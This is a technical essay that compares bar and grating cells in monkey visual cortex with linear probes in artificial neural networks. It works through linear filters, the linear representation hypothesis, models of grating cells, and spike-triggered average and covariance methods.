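# Bar cells, grating cells and linear probes: can linear tools miss nonlinear features in neural networks?

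## Linear filters and linear probes

Some neurons in the visual cortex of monkeys respond to a single bar but stop responding when more bars are added to form a grating, a pattern of parallel, equally spaced bars. Others respond to the grating but not to the single bar. Petkov and Kruizinga (1997), in *Computational models of visual neurons*, call these bar cells and grating cells. Both are hard to describe with the simplest model of a neuron, a weighted sum of the brightnesses in the image, because the bar contributes the same amount to the sum whether it is alone or part of a grating.

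Researchers also use weighted sums to study artificial neural networks. A linear probe, one of their standard tools, adds up a network's internal values with fixed weights to test whether the network carries information about some property of its input, such as whether a photograph contains a lion or whether a sentence is true. If a weighted sum cannot describe a bar cell, a probe might miss features in a network that behave like bar cells. Whether it misses them depends on which values go into the sum.

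### Filters and the superposition test

A function f is linear if it satisfies superposition, meaning that f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y) for any two inputs x and y, and if scaling the input scales the output by the same factor. A linear filter is a linear function that multiplies each input value, such as the brightness of a pixel, by a fixed weight and adds up the results. The review *Models of Neuronal Stimulus-Response Functions* writes this as the dot product w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_Dx_D, where x is an image of D pixels and w is the list of weights.

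A filter with weights (−1, 2, −1) acts on three pixels in a row, with brightness measured as the difference from a grey background. A bright bar on the centre pixel, (0, 1, 0), gives 2. Bright pixels on either side of a grey centre, (1, 0, 1), give −2. The sum of these two images, (1, 1, 1), gives 0, which is the sum of 2 and −2, as linearity requires.

A neuron's pattern of weights is its receptive field. *The statistics of how natural images drive the responses of neurons* defines a receptive field as a function that weights and sums inputs across space and time. Simple cells are the neurons in the primary visual cortex that come closest to being filters. Their receptive fields resemble a small patch of grating, with stripes of positive and negative weight that fade out towards the edge.

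Because a firing rate cannot be negative, models of simple cells rectify the weighted sum, setting negative values to zero and leaving positive ones unchanged. *Computational models of cortical visual processing* (Heeger, Simoncelli and Movshon, 1996) explains that, on the usual interpretation, one cell carries the positive part of the sum and another carries the negative part. Many artificial networks use the same operation, called ReLU.

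Rectifying a linear filter is enough to make it nonlinear. The rectified three-pixel filter gives 2 for the centre bar and 0 for the two flanking pixels, but for all three together it gives 0 rather than their sum, 2. Like a bar cell, this unit responds to the bar alone and stops responding when the flanking pixels are also lit. It is not a bar cell, though, because it gives 4 for a grating of alternating dark and light pixels, (−1, 1, −1), which is twice its response to the bar alone.

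A linear filter that responds to a bar must also respond to some smooth grating. Any image is a weighted sum of smooth gratings of various spacings, orientations and positions, if an even change of brightness counts as the coarsest grating. By superposition, a filter that gave zero for every grating would therefore give zero for the bar too. The same holds for a rectified filter. Shifting a grating by half its spacing swaps light and dark, which flips the sign of the filter's sum, so the rectified output can be zero in both positions only if the sum is zero. A cell that responds to bars but to no grating therefore can't be a linear filter, rectified or not, though a failure to respond to one particular grating is little evidence against a filter. Petkov and Kruizinga cite recordings from 1976 of many cells that responded strongly to single bars and edges but not to smooth gratings.

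The linear description is appealing because it makes a neuron's responses predictable. Heeger and colleagues point out that if you measure a linear neuron's response to each pixel separately, you can predict its response to any image. Real simple cells are not this predictable, even when rectification is added to the model. A typical simple cell responds vigorously to a grating that moves in its preferred direction and not at all to a grating at right angles to it. The linear model predicts that superimposing the second grating on the first will not change the response, but the response drops to about half. Heeger and colleagues explain the drop by dividing each cell's output by the pooled activity of its neighbours. Simple cells, which gave rise to the linear model, thus show a mild form of nonlinear selectivity, in which the response to a combination is not the sum of the responses to its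 parts, and bar cells show an extreme form of it.

### Linear probes

An artificial neural network consists of layers of units. A typical unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant and applies a nonlinear step such as rectification. For a given input, the values of all the units in a layer form a list, the activation vector h. A feature here is a property of the input that the activations carry and a researcher wants to read. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) uses the word about as broadly, for any concept or relation that researchers try to measure in a network's representations or change by intervening on them.

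For a yes-or-no property, a linear probe computes

sign(w·h + b),

where w holds one weight for each unit in the layer and the constant b sets the threshold. A positive result means yes. Geometrically, the probe draws a flat boundary through the space of activation vectors, and w is the direction at right angles to that boundary.

The name comes from Alain and Bengio's *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), which compares probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. The researcher runs a trained network on labelled inputs, records h at the chosen layer, and fits w and b so that the probe's predictions match the labels as closely as possible. The network's own weights stay fixed. The probe's score is its accuracy on inputs that were not used for fitting. With more than two classes, the probe has a row of weights for each class, and a softmax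 function turns its outputs into probabilities. A property is linearly readable at a specified layer, over a specified set of inputs, if a linear probe can predict it from h.

The reasons for preferring linear probes are partly practical. Fitting one is a convex problem, as Alain and Bengio note, so training cannot get stuck in a poor local solution, and a bad score is unlikely to result from a failure of training. Probes usually need little computation and memory, but the first layers of the image classifier Inception v3 have a few million values each, and a single probe on one of them would take up gigabytes. Alain and Bengio therefore fitted their probes there to a random subset of the values.

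The stronger reason to prefer a linear probe is that it is unlikely to solve the task by itself. A sufficiently powerful classifier could learn to recognise lions from raw pixels, so its success on an inner layer would be no evidence that the network had done any of the processing needed to recognise them. To test for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, also trained probes on randomised labels. They found that linear and bilinear probes best separated real structure in the network's representations from the probe's own learning. However, small neural networks were the most accurate probes on the harder task of predicting which words in a sentence depend grammatically on which, and Hewitt and Liang concluded that a bilinear probe could not extract some information about sentence structure.

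Researchers still choose linear probes on these grounds. *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026) uses linear probes in its main experiments. It reports that nonlinear probes raised accuracy across several models but did not change the conclusions, including how accuracy rises and falls from layer to layer. This supports the trend across layers for the properties it tested, but it is not evidence about features that only a nonlinear probe can read.

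Lee and Kondor (2026) give a more principled argument in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*. Two networks with identical outputs can hold the same information in different coordinates, so that one network's activation vectors are a stretched, rotated or shifted version of the other's. A fair family of probes should be unaffected by this difference. Lee and Kondor prove that if the family must also be limited in size (a finite-dimensional linear space of scoring functions), only polynomials up to some fixed degree qualify. Linear probes are the first degree. The second degree adds products of pairs of activations, and a product is one way to express "this bar, but not together with that one". On this view, a researcher who uses only linear probes has chosen to leave the computation of such combinations to the network.

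### One unit or a whole layer

A linear filter describes one unit as a function of the image, while a linear probe reads a property from a whole layer. Much of the confusion about what linear tools can miss comes from treating the two as the same.

Suppose a layer contains a unit that gives 1 for a single bar and 0 for a grating or a blank screen, wherever the bars fall. No linear filter on the pixels describes this unit, but a linear probe on its layer can detect single bars without error, using a weight of 1 on that unit, 0 on all the others, and b = −0.5. This works because the earlier layers have already computed the nonlinear feature. The probe's output, w·h(x) + b, is linear in h, but it can be as nonlinear in the image x as h itself is. A linear probe is the same as a linear filter with a threshold only when the "layer" is the image, and it then misses the same features as the filter.

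Alain and Bengio fitted probes at successive depths of ResNet-50, an image classifier, to predict which of ImageNet's 1,000 categories a photograph belonged to. The probe at the input was wrong 99% of the time, barely better than guessing. The error was 94% after the first block of layers, 67% after the tenth and 31% after the last. The input figure probably exaggerates the contrast. Alain and Bengio kept the probes small by averaging each channel over the whole image, and if they also did this at the input, that probe received only three numbers, the mean red, green and blue. But the steady fall from block to block does not depend on the input figure.

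The later layers cannot contain more information about the photograph than the pixels do, because each layer computes its values from the one before. They can, however, change the form of that information. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a photograph of a lion next to the same file printed as hexadecimal code. Both contain the same information, but a person could quickly recognize the lion only in the photograph. A linear probe tests whether a property is in a form that a linear function can read. *Excess Separability* (2026) describes the consensus that a failed probe shows only that the property is not linearly decodable at the point tested. The same property may be easy to read one layer later. A successful probe does not point to any single unit, because w may combine hundreds of units, none of which is selective for the property alone.

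### The linear representation hypothesis

Nothing in the mathematics obliges a network to arrange its features so that a weighted sum can find them. The expectation that it will do so goes by the name of the linear representation hypothesis, and its best-known example comes from word embeddings, the lists of numbers that language models assign to words. Subtracting the vector for "queen" from the vector for "king" gives roughly the same result as subtracting "woman" from "man", as though gender were a direction in the space. In 2022 a group at Anthropic generalised the idea in *Toy Models of Superposition*, to the effect that networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. (The "superposition" of that title is the storage of more features than a layer has dimensions, and has nothing to do with the superposition test.)

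Lewis Smith (2024), in *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, distinguishes two forms of the linear representation hypothesis. The strong form holds that all the features a network uses are linear directions, and the weak form holds only that some are. Smith regards the weak form as well supported but the strong form as much more speculative, because finding many features that lie along directions is poor evidence that the rest do.

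Calling a feature a "direction" can mean two things, which Chris Olah separates in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). The first is that each feature is one-dimensional. The second is that features behave linearly, so that their vectors add when they occur together and a feature's vector grows longer when the feature is more intense. Olah thinks the second claim is the deeper one. It amounts to the superposition test, applied to how a network combines features rather than to how a unit responds to an image. A two-dimensional feature violates the first claim but can still satisfy the second.

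Lee and colleagues criticize the weak form more strongly than Smith does. Nothing can refute it, because its defender can always reply that a counterexample was not one of the "some". A single counterexample is enough to refute the strong form, and they list several, including the days of the week, which some language models arrange in a circle. They also counted 11 new papers that used the phrase in 2023 and 447 in 2025. A large share of those they classified assume the hypothesis to justify linear tools.

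They propose that each claim cover one feature and name the model, the layer, the feature and the dataset. The feature then counts as linearly represented if some choice of weights and constant keeps the probe's average error on that dataset below a stated tolerance. They treat whether the network uses the feature as a separate question. A probe cannot settle it, so a researcher has to alter the activations and see whether the output changes accordingly.

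Each of the four items can change the conclusion. "Gender" may mean the change from "king" to "queen" in one study and assumptions about a nurse's gender in another. GloVe, a set of word embeddings from 2014, scored 75% on one collection of analogies and under 30% on a larger one.

The bar example shows that the dataset alone can determine whether a property is linearly readable. Each image has a bar at the left pixel, the right pixel or both, and a linear probe with weights w₁ and w₃ on those pixels and bias b is trained to detect "exactly one bar". The probe can succeed on a dataset of one-bar and two-bar images because total brightness separates them. Adding blank images makes this impossible. A blank image scores b, so b must be below zero. Each one-bar image must score above zero, so both weights must be larger than −b. The two-bar image then scores w₁ + w₃ + b, which is more than −b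 and therefore above zero, so the probe wrongly classifies it as having exactly one bar.

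## Bar cells and grating cells in monkey visual cortex

### Simple, complex and hypercomplex cells

The usual names for cells in the visual cortex come from David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel. They recorded from one cell at a time in anaesthetised animals and looked for the spot, slit, dark bar or edge that made it fire most. Hubel and Wiesel (1968), in *Receptive fields and functional architecture of monkey striate cortex*, classified most of the 272 cells they studied in macaques as one of three types. (The striate cortex is the primary visual cortex, or V1.)

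Twenty-five of the cells were simple. The receptive field of a simple cell has separate "on" and "off" regions with straight, parallel borders, and a map of these regions was enough to predict the best stimulus for the cell. Another 177 cells were complex. They fired for a line at the cell's preferred angle wherever it fell in the receptive field, so the field could not be mapped into separate "on" and "off" regions. The other 53 were hypercomplex. They fired for a short line, less for a longer one, and usually not at all once the line was long enough.

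Hypercomplex cells are a little like bar cells, because both stop responding when a good stimulus is extended. But a hypercomplex cell stops when the stimulus is made longer, while a bar cell stops when more bars appear beside the first and may respond well to a long bar.

The counts depended on what the experimenters showed the monkeys. In their early monkey experiments, Hubel and Wiesel did not yet know that hypercomplex cells existed and did not vary the length of their lines systematically, so they thought the true share of these cells might be higher. Likewise, an experimenter who shows only single lines will miss cells that respond only to gratings. Physiologists used gratings in the 1970s, mostly to argue over whether cells in V1 detect bars and edges or measure the spacing of gratings. Petkov and Kruizinga consider this settled for simple cells, since a filter with a striped receptive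 field does both. They suspect that the argument drew attention away from cells that respond only to bars or only to gratings.

### Grating cells

Rüdiger von der Heydt, Esther Peterhans and Max Dürsteler found grating cells in V1 and the neighbouring area V2, and reported them in a 1991 book chapter and a 1992 paper, *Periodic-pattern-selective cells in monkey visual cortex*. *A Computational Model of Monkey Grating Cells for Oriented Repetitive Alternating Patterns* (Lourens, Nakadai and colleagues, 2001) quotes their estimate that grating cells make up about 4% of the cells in V1 and 1.6% of those in V2.

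A single bar produced little or no response. As von der Heydt's group added bars, most cells began to respond at two to five bars according to Petkov and Kruizinga, or at two to six cycles according to Lourens and colleagues (a cycle is one light bar and one dark bar). In most cells, the response then grew linearly with each added bar until it levelled off at 4 to 14 cycles, with a median of 7.5. Further bars reduced the response in some cells. Making the bars longer had much the same effect as adding more of them.

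Contrast mattered much less. The most sensitive cells began to fire at a contrast of 1% and levelled off at 3%, so their response to contrast was almost all-or-nothing. When a grating drifted across the receptive field, the cells fired steadily, without a burst for each passing bar, and the direction of movement made no difference.

Grating cells were also more selective than simple cells for spacing and orientation. Their preferred gratings had between 2.6 and 19 cycles per degree of visual angle. The range of spacings that produced at least half the maximum response had a median width of one octave (a factor of two in cycles per degree), compared with 1.4 octaves for simple cells. The corresponding range of orientations was about 20° for grating cells and 40° for simple cells.

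Von der Heydt's group used checkerboards to test whether the cells respond to bars or to any regular repetition. Each row of a checkerboard alternates between light and dark, as a grating does. A grating cell responded when its preferred spacing and orientation matched the diagonals, but not when they matched the rows and columns. Along a diagonal, squares of the same brightness touch at their corners and form a jagged bar, while light and dark squares alternate down a column. A linear filter with long, narrow stripes of weight responds to the diagonals, but averages each column to almost nothing. These results therefore fit a linear first stage and do not distinguish grating cells from simple cells.

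In another test, the group made a grating less regular by shifting every other bar sideways by a fraction of a cycle. The response fell as the shift grew.

### The evidence for bar cells

There is much less evidence for bar cells than for grating cells. While studying grating cells, von der Heydt's group also found cells that responded to single bars but not to square-wave gratings (gratings with sharp-edged bars) of any spacing. Petkov and Kruizinga named these bar cells. They use the name more broadly for any cell that responds most to a single bar and less as parallel bars are added, and they say that such cells had not been studied well enough. Apart from the 1992 observation by von der Heydt's group, they cite one survey of monkey cells and one cell in a cat.

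In their survey, *Quantitative studies of single-cell properties in monkey striate cortex*, Schiller, Finlay and Volman (1976) compared responses to moving bars, square-wave gratings and smooth, sine-wave gratings. Most of their cells responded selectively to sine-wave gratings, so the ones that responded only to bars and edges must have been a minority. They also found that they could not predict which sine-wave grating worked best for a cell from the layout of its receptive field. This is hard to reconcile with the linear model even for ordinary cells, because the weights of a linear filter determine its response to every grating.

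The cat cell comes from a two-page note by Blakemore and Tobin (1972), *Lateral inhibition between orientation detectors in the cat's visual cortex*. As Petkov and Kruizinga describe the experiment, Blakemore and Tobin found the region in which a single bar made the cell respond, then kept the bar there and filled the rest of the visual field with a grating. When the grating was parallel to the bar, the cell's firing fell to its spontaneous rate. The effect weakened as they rotated the grating away from parallel.

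Born and Tootell (1991), in *Single-unit and 2-deoxyglucose studies of side inhibition in macaque striate cortex*, report similar behaviour in far more cells. They recorded from layers 2 and 3 of macaque V1, in the "interblobs", which lie between patches that stain darkly for a metabolic enzyme. Of these cells, 70% responded poorly to a full-field grating compared with single bars, edges or a limited patch of grating. The usual reason was what they call side inhibition, in which each added cycle of the grating reduces the response further. Added bars could inhibit the cell even when they fell inside the region where a single bar excited it. As in the cat, a surrounding grating inhibited the cell more when its orientation was similar to that of the central pattern.

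Born and Tootell also mapped active tissue by its uptake of a labelled sugar. The maps suggested that side inhibition is common throughout the interblob tissue of these upper layers but weak or absent from layer 4A down to layer 6. Layers 2 and 3 supply most of the signals that V1 sends to V2 and beyond. Born and Tootell therefore proposed that these cells act as "contour-pass filters", which remove repetitive texture and pass on the outlines of objects.

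The 70% can't be used as an estimate of how common bar cells are, because it includes cells that respond to a small patch of grating and cells that respond poorly rather than not at all. It does show that a preference for isolated bars is common in part of V1, so the cells that von der Heydt's group noticed may be at the far end of a continuum. Later work on inhibition from the surround also supports this. Cavanaugh, Bair and Movshon (2002) found that in broadly tuned cells, the surround orientation that inhibited most tended to match the orientation of the pattern in the centre, even if the cell itself preferred another orientation. So the inhibition depends at least partly on how the centre and surround compare, which is hard to explain with a fixed set of inhibitory weights. It is well established that many V1 cells prefer a lone bar to a grating, but the evidence for a distinct type that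 doesn't respond to any grating still comes from a few brief reports.

### When the responses rule out a filter

A cell that responds to one bar but not to one grating could still be a linear filter. For example, the earlier three-pixel filter (−1, 2, −1), with its weights halved, gives 1 for the centre bar alone and 0 for all three bars.

It does respond to gratings with other spacings. If the three positions are a distance λ apart, the filter's largest response to a sine-wave grating with f cycles per unit of distance and an amplitude of 1 is

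|W(f)| = 1 − cos(2πλf).

This is zero at f = 1/λ, the frequency of the three bars. It reaches its maximum of 2 at f = 1/(2λ), the frequency of the alternating grating, to which the three-pixel filter responded twice as strongly as to the bar.

As explained above, superposition implies that any linear filter that responds to a bar must respond to some grating. The Fourier transform gives the exact condition. Let w(x) be the filter's weight at position x, measured across the bars, and let W(f) be the Fourier transform of w, which gives the strength and position of each sine wave in the pattern of weights. As a grating of frequency f and amplitude 1 slides past, the weighted sum varies smoothly between +|W(f)| and −|W(f)|. If W(f) is not zero, the sum is zero at only two positions in each cycle, half a cycle apart. Most simple cells come close to this. *Spatial summation in the receptive fields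 of simple cells* (Movshon, Thompson and Tolhurst, 1978) reports many cells in the cat with two such "null" positions. A filter that does not respond to a grating of frequency f at any position must have W(f) = 0, and if this is true at every frequency, all its weights are zero.

The argument extends to cells that respond to gratings weakly. In a row of N pixels, a bar one pixel wide is exactly the average of N gratings:

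bar(x) = (1/N) × the sum of cos(2πkx/N) over k = 0, 1, …, N − 1.

All N gratings peak at the bar's position, x = 0, with the same brightness as the bar, and they cancel everywhere else. (The k = 0 grating is uniform light.) A linear filter's response to the bar is the average of its responses to these gratings, so at least one of them must excite it at least as much as the bar does. A cell that responds more strongly to a one-pixel bar than to any grating of the same peak brightness is therefore neither a linear filter nor a rectified linear filter.

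Adding a firing threshold does not change this, because if the bar takes the weighted sum over the threshold, some grating does too. Wider bars can be an exception. For a bar three pixels wide, the best grating may produce only about 70% of the bar's sum, so a unit with a threshold between the two would respond to the bar but not the grating, as a bar cell does. Raising the grating's contrast would make the unit respond to it as well, showing that the unit is not a bar cell.

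Von der Heydt's group used square-wave gratings. A square wave of frequency f is a sum of sine waves with frequencies f, 3f, 5f and so on, whose effects can cancel at some positions of the grating but not at all of them. As the grating slides by one cycle, the sine wave at 3f goes through three cycles and the one at 5f through five, so the sum of their effects stays at zero only if each effect is zero. Finding no response to any square-wave grating, in any position, is therefore as strong a result as finding no response to any sine wave.

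The brightness of the background matters more, because the argument requires gratings whose dark bars are as far below the background as the light bars are above it. Adding light bars to a dark screen also makes the whole picture brighter, which can stop a filter from responding. For example, suppose a filter has a weight of 1 at the centre and −1 at each of the ten positions on either side. A single light bar at the centre gives 1. Light bars at every second position give 1 − 10 = −9, which rectification turns into 0, and no other grating of added light bars makes the filter respond as long as the bars are at most ten positions apart. If the gaps in the first grating are instead as dark as the bars are light, the ten dark positions add 10 and the sum is 1, the same as for the single bar.

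Petkov and Kruizinga do not mention the background in their summary of the 1992 recordings. If the gratings were balanced around that background, the cells that responded to single bars but not to any square-wave grating cannot be filters.

Sliding the surrounding grating would test whether Blakemore and Tobin's cell is a linear filter. In a linear filter, the surround adds a fixed amount to the cell's response to the bar, and moving a balanced grating by half a cycle reverses the sign of that amount. A grating that reduces the response in one position would therefore increase it in the other. If the response falls in both positions, the cell is not a linear filter.

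Grating cells respond steadily to a drifting grating, which rules out a rectified filter. The filter's weighted sum for a balanced grating is negative for half of each cycle, so a rectified filter would give no response during that half. Complex cells also respond steadily, but grating cells differ from them in responding weakly to single bars.

A unit with three weights of 0.4 and a threshold of 1 can reproduce the grating cell's weak response to a single bar, so that response alone proves little. One bar gives 0.4, two give 0.8 and three give 1.2, so the unit fires only for all three. But a single bar with three times the contrast also gives 1.2, and the unit responds to it exactly as it does to the grating.

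In a filter with a threshold, contrast and number of bars are interchangeable, but the measurements make that unlikely for real grating cells. Suppose a cell needs two cycles of a grating at 50% contrast before it fires. To fire at 1% contrast as well, a filter with the same threshold would need roughly fifty times as much total weight, spread over about a hundred cycles. The most sensitive grating cells did fire at 1%, and in the cells tested with increasing numbers of bars, the response had levelled off by 14 cycles. A direct test would be to show a cell a single bar at full contrast. If the cell doesn't respond to the bar but still responds to a faint grating, no filter with a threshold and a receptive field of reasonable size can explain both results.

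### How a network of filters could produce both cells

Von der Heydt and his colleagues suggested a simple mechanism for grating cells, in which the cell's output is the smallest response among several rectified filters placed side by side. If any one filter doesn't respond, neither does the cell, no matter how much the contrast of a single bar is increased. This is a graded version of the logical AND. Petkov and Kruizinga object that the model would also respond to a bar with an edge beside it, and to gratings with two or three times the preferred number of cycles.

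Their own model starts with simple cells. The receptive field is a Gabor function, a striped pattern that fades out from the centre:

g(x, y) = exp(−(x² + γ²y²)/(2σ²)) · cos(2πx/λ + φ).

Here x runs across the stripes and y along them, λ is the spacing of the stripes, and σ sets the size of the field. Petkov and Kruizinga set σ to 0.56λ, which gives a bandwidth of one octave, and γ to 0.5, which makes the field twice as long as it is wide. The central stripe is positive when φ = 0 (a "centre-on" cell) and negative when φ = π (a "centre-off" cell). The model multiplies the image by g, sums the products, divides by the average local brightness, and applies a function that levels off at high contrast and removes negative values.

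The AND comes in the second step, which they call a grating subunit. It examines a line that runs across the bars and is three periods long, divided into six intervals of half a period each. In the first, third and fifth intervals it takes the strongest response of any centre-on cell, and in the second, fourth and sixth the strongest response of any centre-off cell. Let M₁ to M₆ be these six values and M the largest of them. The subunit's output is

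q = 1 if every one of the six values is at least 0.9M, and q = 0 otherwise.

Three light bars at the right spacing satisfy the condition, because centre-on cells respond at the bars and centre-off cells at the gaps. One or two bars leave some intervals with weak responses, and the output is 0. Comparing the six values with their own maximum makes the subunit almost independent of contrast, as the real cells are above 3%. (Taken literally, the condition also holds when all six values are zero, so a program needs the extra requirement that M be positive.)

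Petkov and Kruizinga apply the condition to simple cells instead of pixels so that the subunit does not respond to checkerboards. A row of pixels in a checkerboard has the alternation that the subunit detects, but the long receptive fields of simple cells average it away.

In the third step, the grating cell adds up the outputs of the subunits in its neighbourhood, with weights that fall off as a Gaussian. This Gaussian is five times as wide as the one in the simple cells, with a standard deviation of 2.8 periods of the grating. Because of this summation, the response grows as bars are added and then levels off, and it depends little on the grating's exact position.

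The bar cell takes one more subtraction. If c is the response of a complex cell and w the response of a grating cell with the same preferred orientation and spacing, the bar cell's response is

b = max(0, c − αw),

where α is a constant. The complex cell in this formula pools simple cells with different values of φ over a small area, and a simple cell can take its place. For a single bar w is zero, so the bar cell copies the complex cell. In a grating w is large, and once αw reaches c the bar cell is silent.

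The weighted sums in this model are all ordinary. Its selectivity comes from the operations between them, mainly the comparison in the subunit and the final rectification.

Petkov and Kruizinga report that their simulated grating cells reproduce all the important properties measured in 1992, with an orientation bandwidth of 22.5° and a frequency bandwidth of 1.1 octaves. Lourens and colleagues disagreed after running the version that Petkov's group had put online. In their tests, the model matched the real cells only in its response to the number of bars. It responded strongly in two separate ranges of frequency, and it was either inactive or firing vigorously, with little in between. This all-or-nothing behaviour arises because q can only be 0 or 1.

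Lourens and colleagues replaced the strict condition with a graded one. Their model averages the responses of complex cells along a line across the bars and extends the line for as long as the responses stay within about 25% of their average. A longer line gives a stronger output. The model matches the measured frequency tuning better, but with the correct orientation bandwidth, its response to one of the checkerboards was only about a third of the real cell's.

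They also ran their model on 338 photographs of textures. It responded to 5 of 61 images in one collection, 32 of 111 in another, and about half of the images in 3 of the third collection's 18 categories (buildings, fabrics and tiles). Petkov and Kruizinga had concluded that grating cells detect oriented texture in general. If the newer model is right, grating cells respond to a narrow range of mostly man-made textures, but neither group tested the photographs on monkeys.

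There is much less data for testing the bar cell model. Petkov and Kruizinga compared it with Blakemore and Tobin's cell by placing a bar inside a grating and rotating the grating. The simulated response was lowest when the bar and grating were parallel, and the inhibition disappeared when the angle between them exceeded 60°. Petkov and Kruizinga call the resemblance to the measured curve "amazing".

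The grating reduced the simulated response to 40% of its original level, while the real cell's response fell to its spontaneous rate. Making α two-thirds larger would fix this, since the grating term αw would then remove the whole response instead of 60% of it. But if the depth of suppression can be adjusted freely, only the shape of the curve is evidence for the model, and the curve comes from one cell in another species. The results of Cavanaugh and colleagues are a more serious problem. In the model, the surround always suppresses the response most at the cell's preferred orientation, but in their broadly tuned cells the most suppressive orientation tended to follow the pattern in the centre.

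Petkov and Kruizinga also looked for support in human perception. They drew two lines across a grating so that the lines and one bar of the grating formed a triangle, and asked 20 people what they saw. All of them described two lines on a striped background. Three mentioned part of a triangle but stressed that it was incomplete. The simulated bar cells likewise responded to the two lines but not to the third side, which was part of the grating. In a photograph of a bottle on a striped tablecloth, the bar cells responded to the outline of the bottle and the grating cells responded to the cloth. The model is therefore a plausible explanation of why people overlook the triangle, but these results are only indirect evidence that V1 contains cells that work this way.

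Petkov and Kruizinga argue that the two cells together carry the same information as the complex cell they come from, since adding their responses gives back the original. By their formula, this is true only when c is at least αw, in which case b + αw equals c. When αw is larger than c, b is zero and the sum is αw regardless of c, so some information about the complex cell's response is lost. But later stages of the visual system can distinguish a contour from a texture directly by which of the two cells is active, which they can't do from the response of a single complex cell.

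## Complex cells and the limits of linear receptive-field mapping

The recordings of bar cells are too few to show how often linear methods go wrong. Complex cells are a better test because they are common in V1. For an ideal complex cell, the standard linear method of mapping a receptive field gives a blank map, no matter how sharply the cell is tuned.

### The spike-triggered average

With the spike-triggered average, an experimenter can map a receptive field without searching for the cell's best stimulus. The experimenter shows a fast sequence of random images, whose pixels vary independently in brightness, and averages the images that came just before each spike. Pixels that tend to be bright before spikes appear bright in the average, and pixels that don't affect the cell appear grey.

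Let x be an image, measured as the difference from grey, and r(x) the cell's firing rate. With enough spikes, the average approaches

E[x r(x)] / E[r(x)],

where E is the mean over all the random images. The denominator only sets the scale, so the derivations below leave it out.

Schwartz, Pillow and colleagues (2006), in *Spike-triggered neural characterization*, explain when the spike-triggered average recovers a cell's filter. Suppose a cell applies one linear filter w, then passes the result through a nonlinear function. The average points along w if the noise favours no direction in the space of images and the nonlinear function shifts the mean of the images that precede spikes. Rectification shifts this mean, so the method recovers the filter of a model simple cell even though the cell as a whole fails the superposition test.

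### A sharply tuned cell with a blank average

Squaring does not shift the mean. Take a cell with the response r = (w·x)² and the three-pixel filter w = (−1, 2, −1). It gives 36 for the image (−1, 2, −1), 36 for the negative of that image, and 0 for uniform light or any other image at right angles to w. Now show it Gaussian noise, with each pixel drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Every image x is exactly as likely as its negative −x, and both produce the same response. Their contributions to the average, x r and −x r, cancel, so

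E[x r] = 0.

The energy model, the usual model of a complex cell, adds two such squares. Its two filters have the same stripes, but one is shifted by a quarter of a cycle, so the sum stays steady as a grating drifts past. The same cancellation applies to this model. Schwartz and colleagues simulated a cell of this kind with 50,000 random stimuli of 48 values each, and the average stimulus over its 4,298 spikes had no visible structure.

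### Recovering the filter from the covariance

The images that precede spikes still differ from the rest. They tend to have a large value of w·x, either positive or negative, so they are more spread out along w than the noise as a whole. The matrix E[xxᵀ r] measures this spread. Its entry for pixels i and j is

E[xᵢxⱼ(w·x)²] = Σₖ Σₗ wₖwₗ E[xᵢxⱼxₖxₗ].

For standard Gaussian noise, the mean of a product of four pixels is a sum over the three ways of pairing them, where a pair counts as 1 if both members are the same pixel and 0 otherwise. Pairing i with j and k with l contributes |w|² when i = j. The other two pairings contribute wᵢwⱼ each. Therefore

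E[xxᵀ r] = |w|²I + 2wwᵀ,

where I is the identity matrix. Multiplying this matrix by w gives 3|w|²w, while multiplying it by any vector at right angles to w gives only |w|² times that vector. After division by the mean response, which is |w|², the variance is 3 along w and 1 in every other direction. So w is the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. Its sign remains unknown, but w and −w describe the same cell.

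Spike-triggered covariance applies this idea to recordings by finding directions in which the images before spikes vary more or less than the noise does. Extra variance suggests an excitatory filter and reduced variance a suppressive one, since images with a large component in a suppressive direction tend not to produce spikes. In the simulated complex cell, two eigenvalues stood out, and their eigenvectors spanned the same plane as the model's two filters.

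The method has stricter stimulus requirements than the average does, because the noise must be Gaussian. In an extreme case, a cell that squares the brightness of a single pixel responds the same way to black and white. If every pixel is either black or white, the cell's response never changes, and no analysis of its spikes can find the filter. The problem is smaller when a filter is spread over many pixels.

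### Stein's lemma

For standard Gaussian noise, the spike-triggered average has a simple interpretation, which follows from Stein's lemma:

E[x r(x)] = E[∇r(x)].

Here ∇r is the gradient, a list of how fast the response changes as each pixel gets brighter. To prove it, let p(x) be the Gaussian density, which is proportional to exp(−|x|²/2) and so satisfies ∂p/∂xᵢ = −xᵢp. Integration by parts then gives

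E[xᵢr] = ∫ xᵢ r p dx = −∫ r (∂p/∂xᵢ) dx = ∫ (∂r/∂xᵢ) p dx = E[∂r/∂xᵢ],

provided that r does not grow so fast that the boundary terms survive.

The average is therefore the cell's mean sensitivity to each pixel over the noise images. For a rectified filter, the gradient is w for half the images and 0 for the other half, so the average is w/2. For the squared filter, the gradient is 2(w·x)w, which points along w as often as against it and averages to zero.

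The average can also be a clean-looking filter that the cell does not contain. If a cell adds the outputs of two rectified filters, k₁ and k₂, the average is (k₁ + k₂)/2 by the lemma. A simulation in *Graphics Processing Unit-Accelerated Code for Computing Second-Order Wiener Kernels and Spike-Triggered Covariance* produced such a mixture, which matched neither of the cell's filters.

### How noise could hide a bar cell

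An experimenter who gets a blank average can at least tell that something is missing. With a bar cell built on a simple cell, the experimenter would probably see no sign of a problem. In Petkov and Kruizinga's model, the bar cell responds like the simple cell unless a grating is present, and noise rarely contains a grating. The two cells therefore have the same gradient for almost every noise image, and nearly the same average.

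A toy cell shows the size of the effect. Each image is a row of seven bars, which are light (+1) or dark (−1) at random. The cell applies the filter (−1, 2, −1) to the middle three bars and rectifies the result, but it falls silent if all seven bars alternate with a light one in the middle. A single light bar on a dark background gives 4. The alternating grating would also give 4 if the cell were only a rectified filter, but the actual response is 0. This grating makes up one image in 128. Without the suppression, the spike-triggered average is

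(0, 0, −0.5, 1, −0.5, 0, 0),

and with it the average is

(0.03, −0.03, −0.48, 1, −0.48, −0.03, 0.03).

If the second list were the cell's filter, the cell's response to the grating would be 93% as strong as its response to the single bar.

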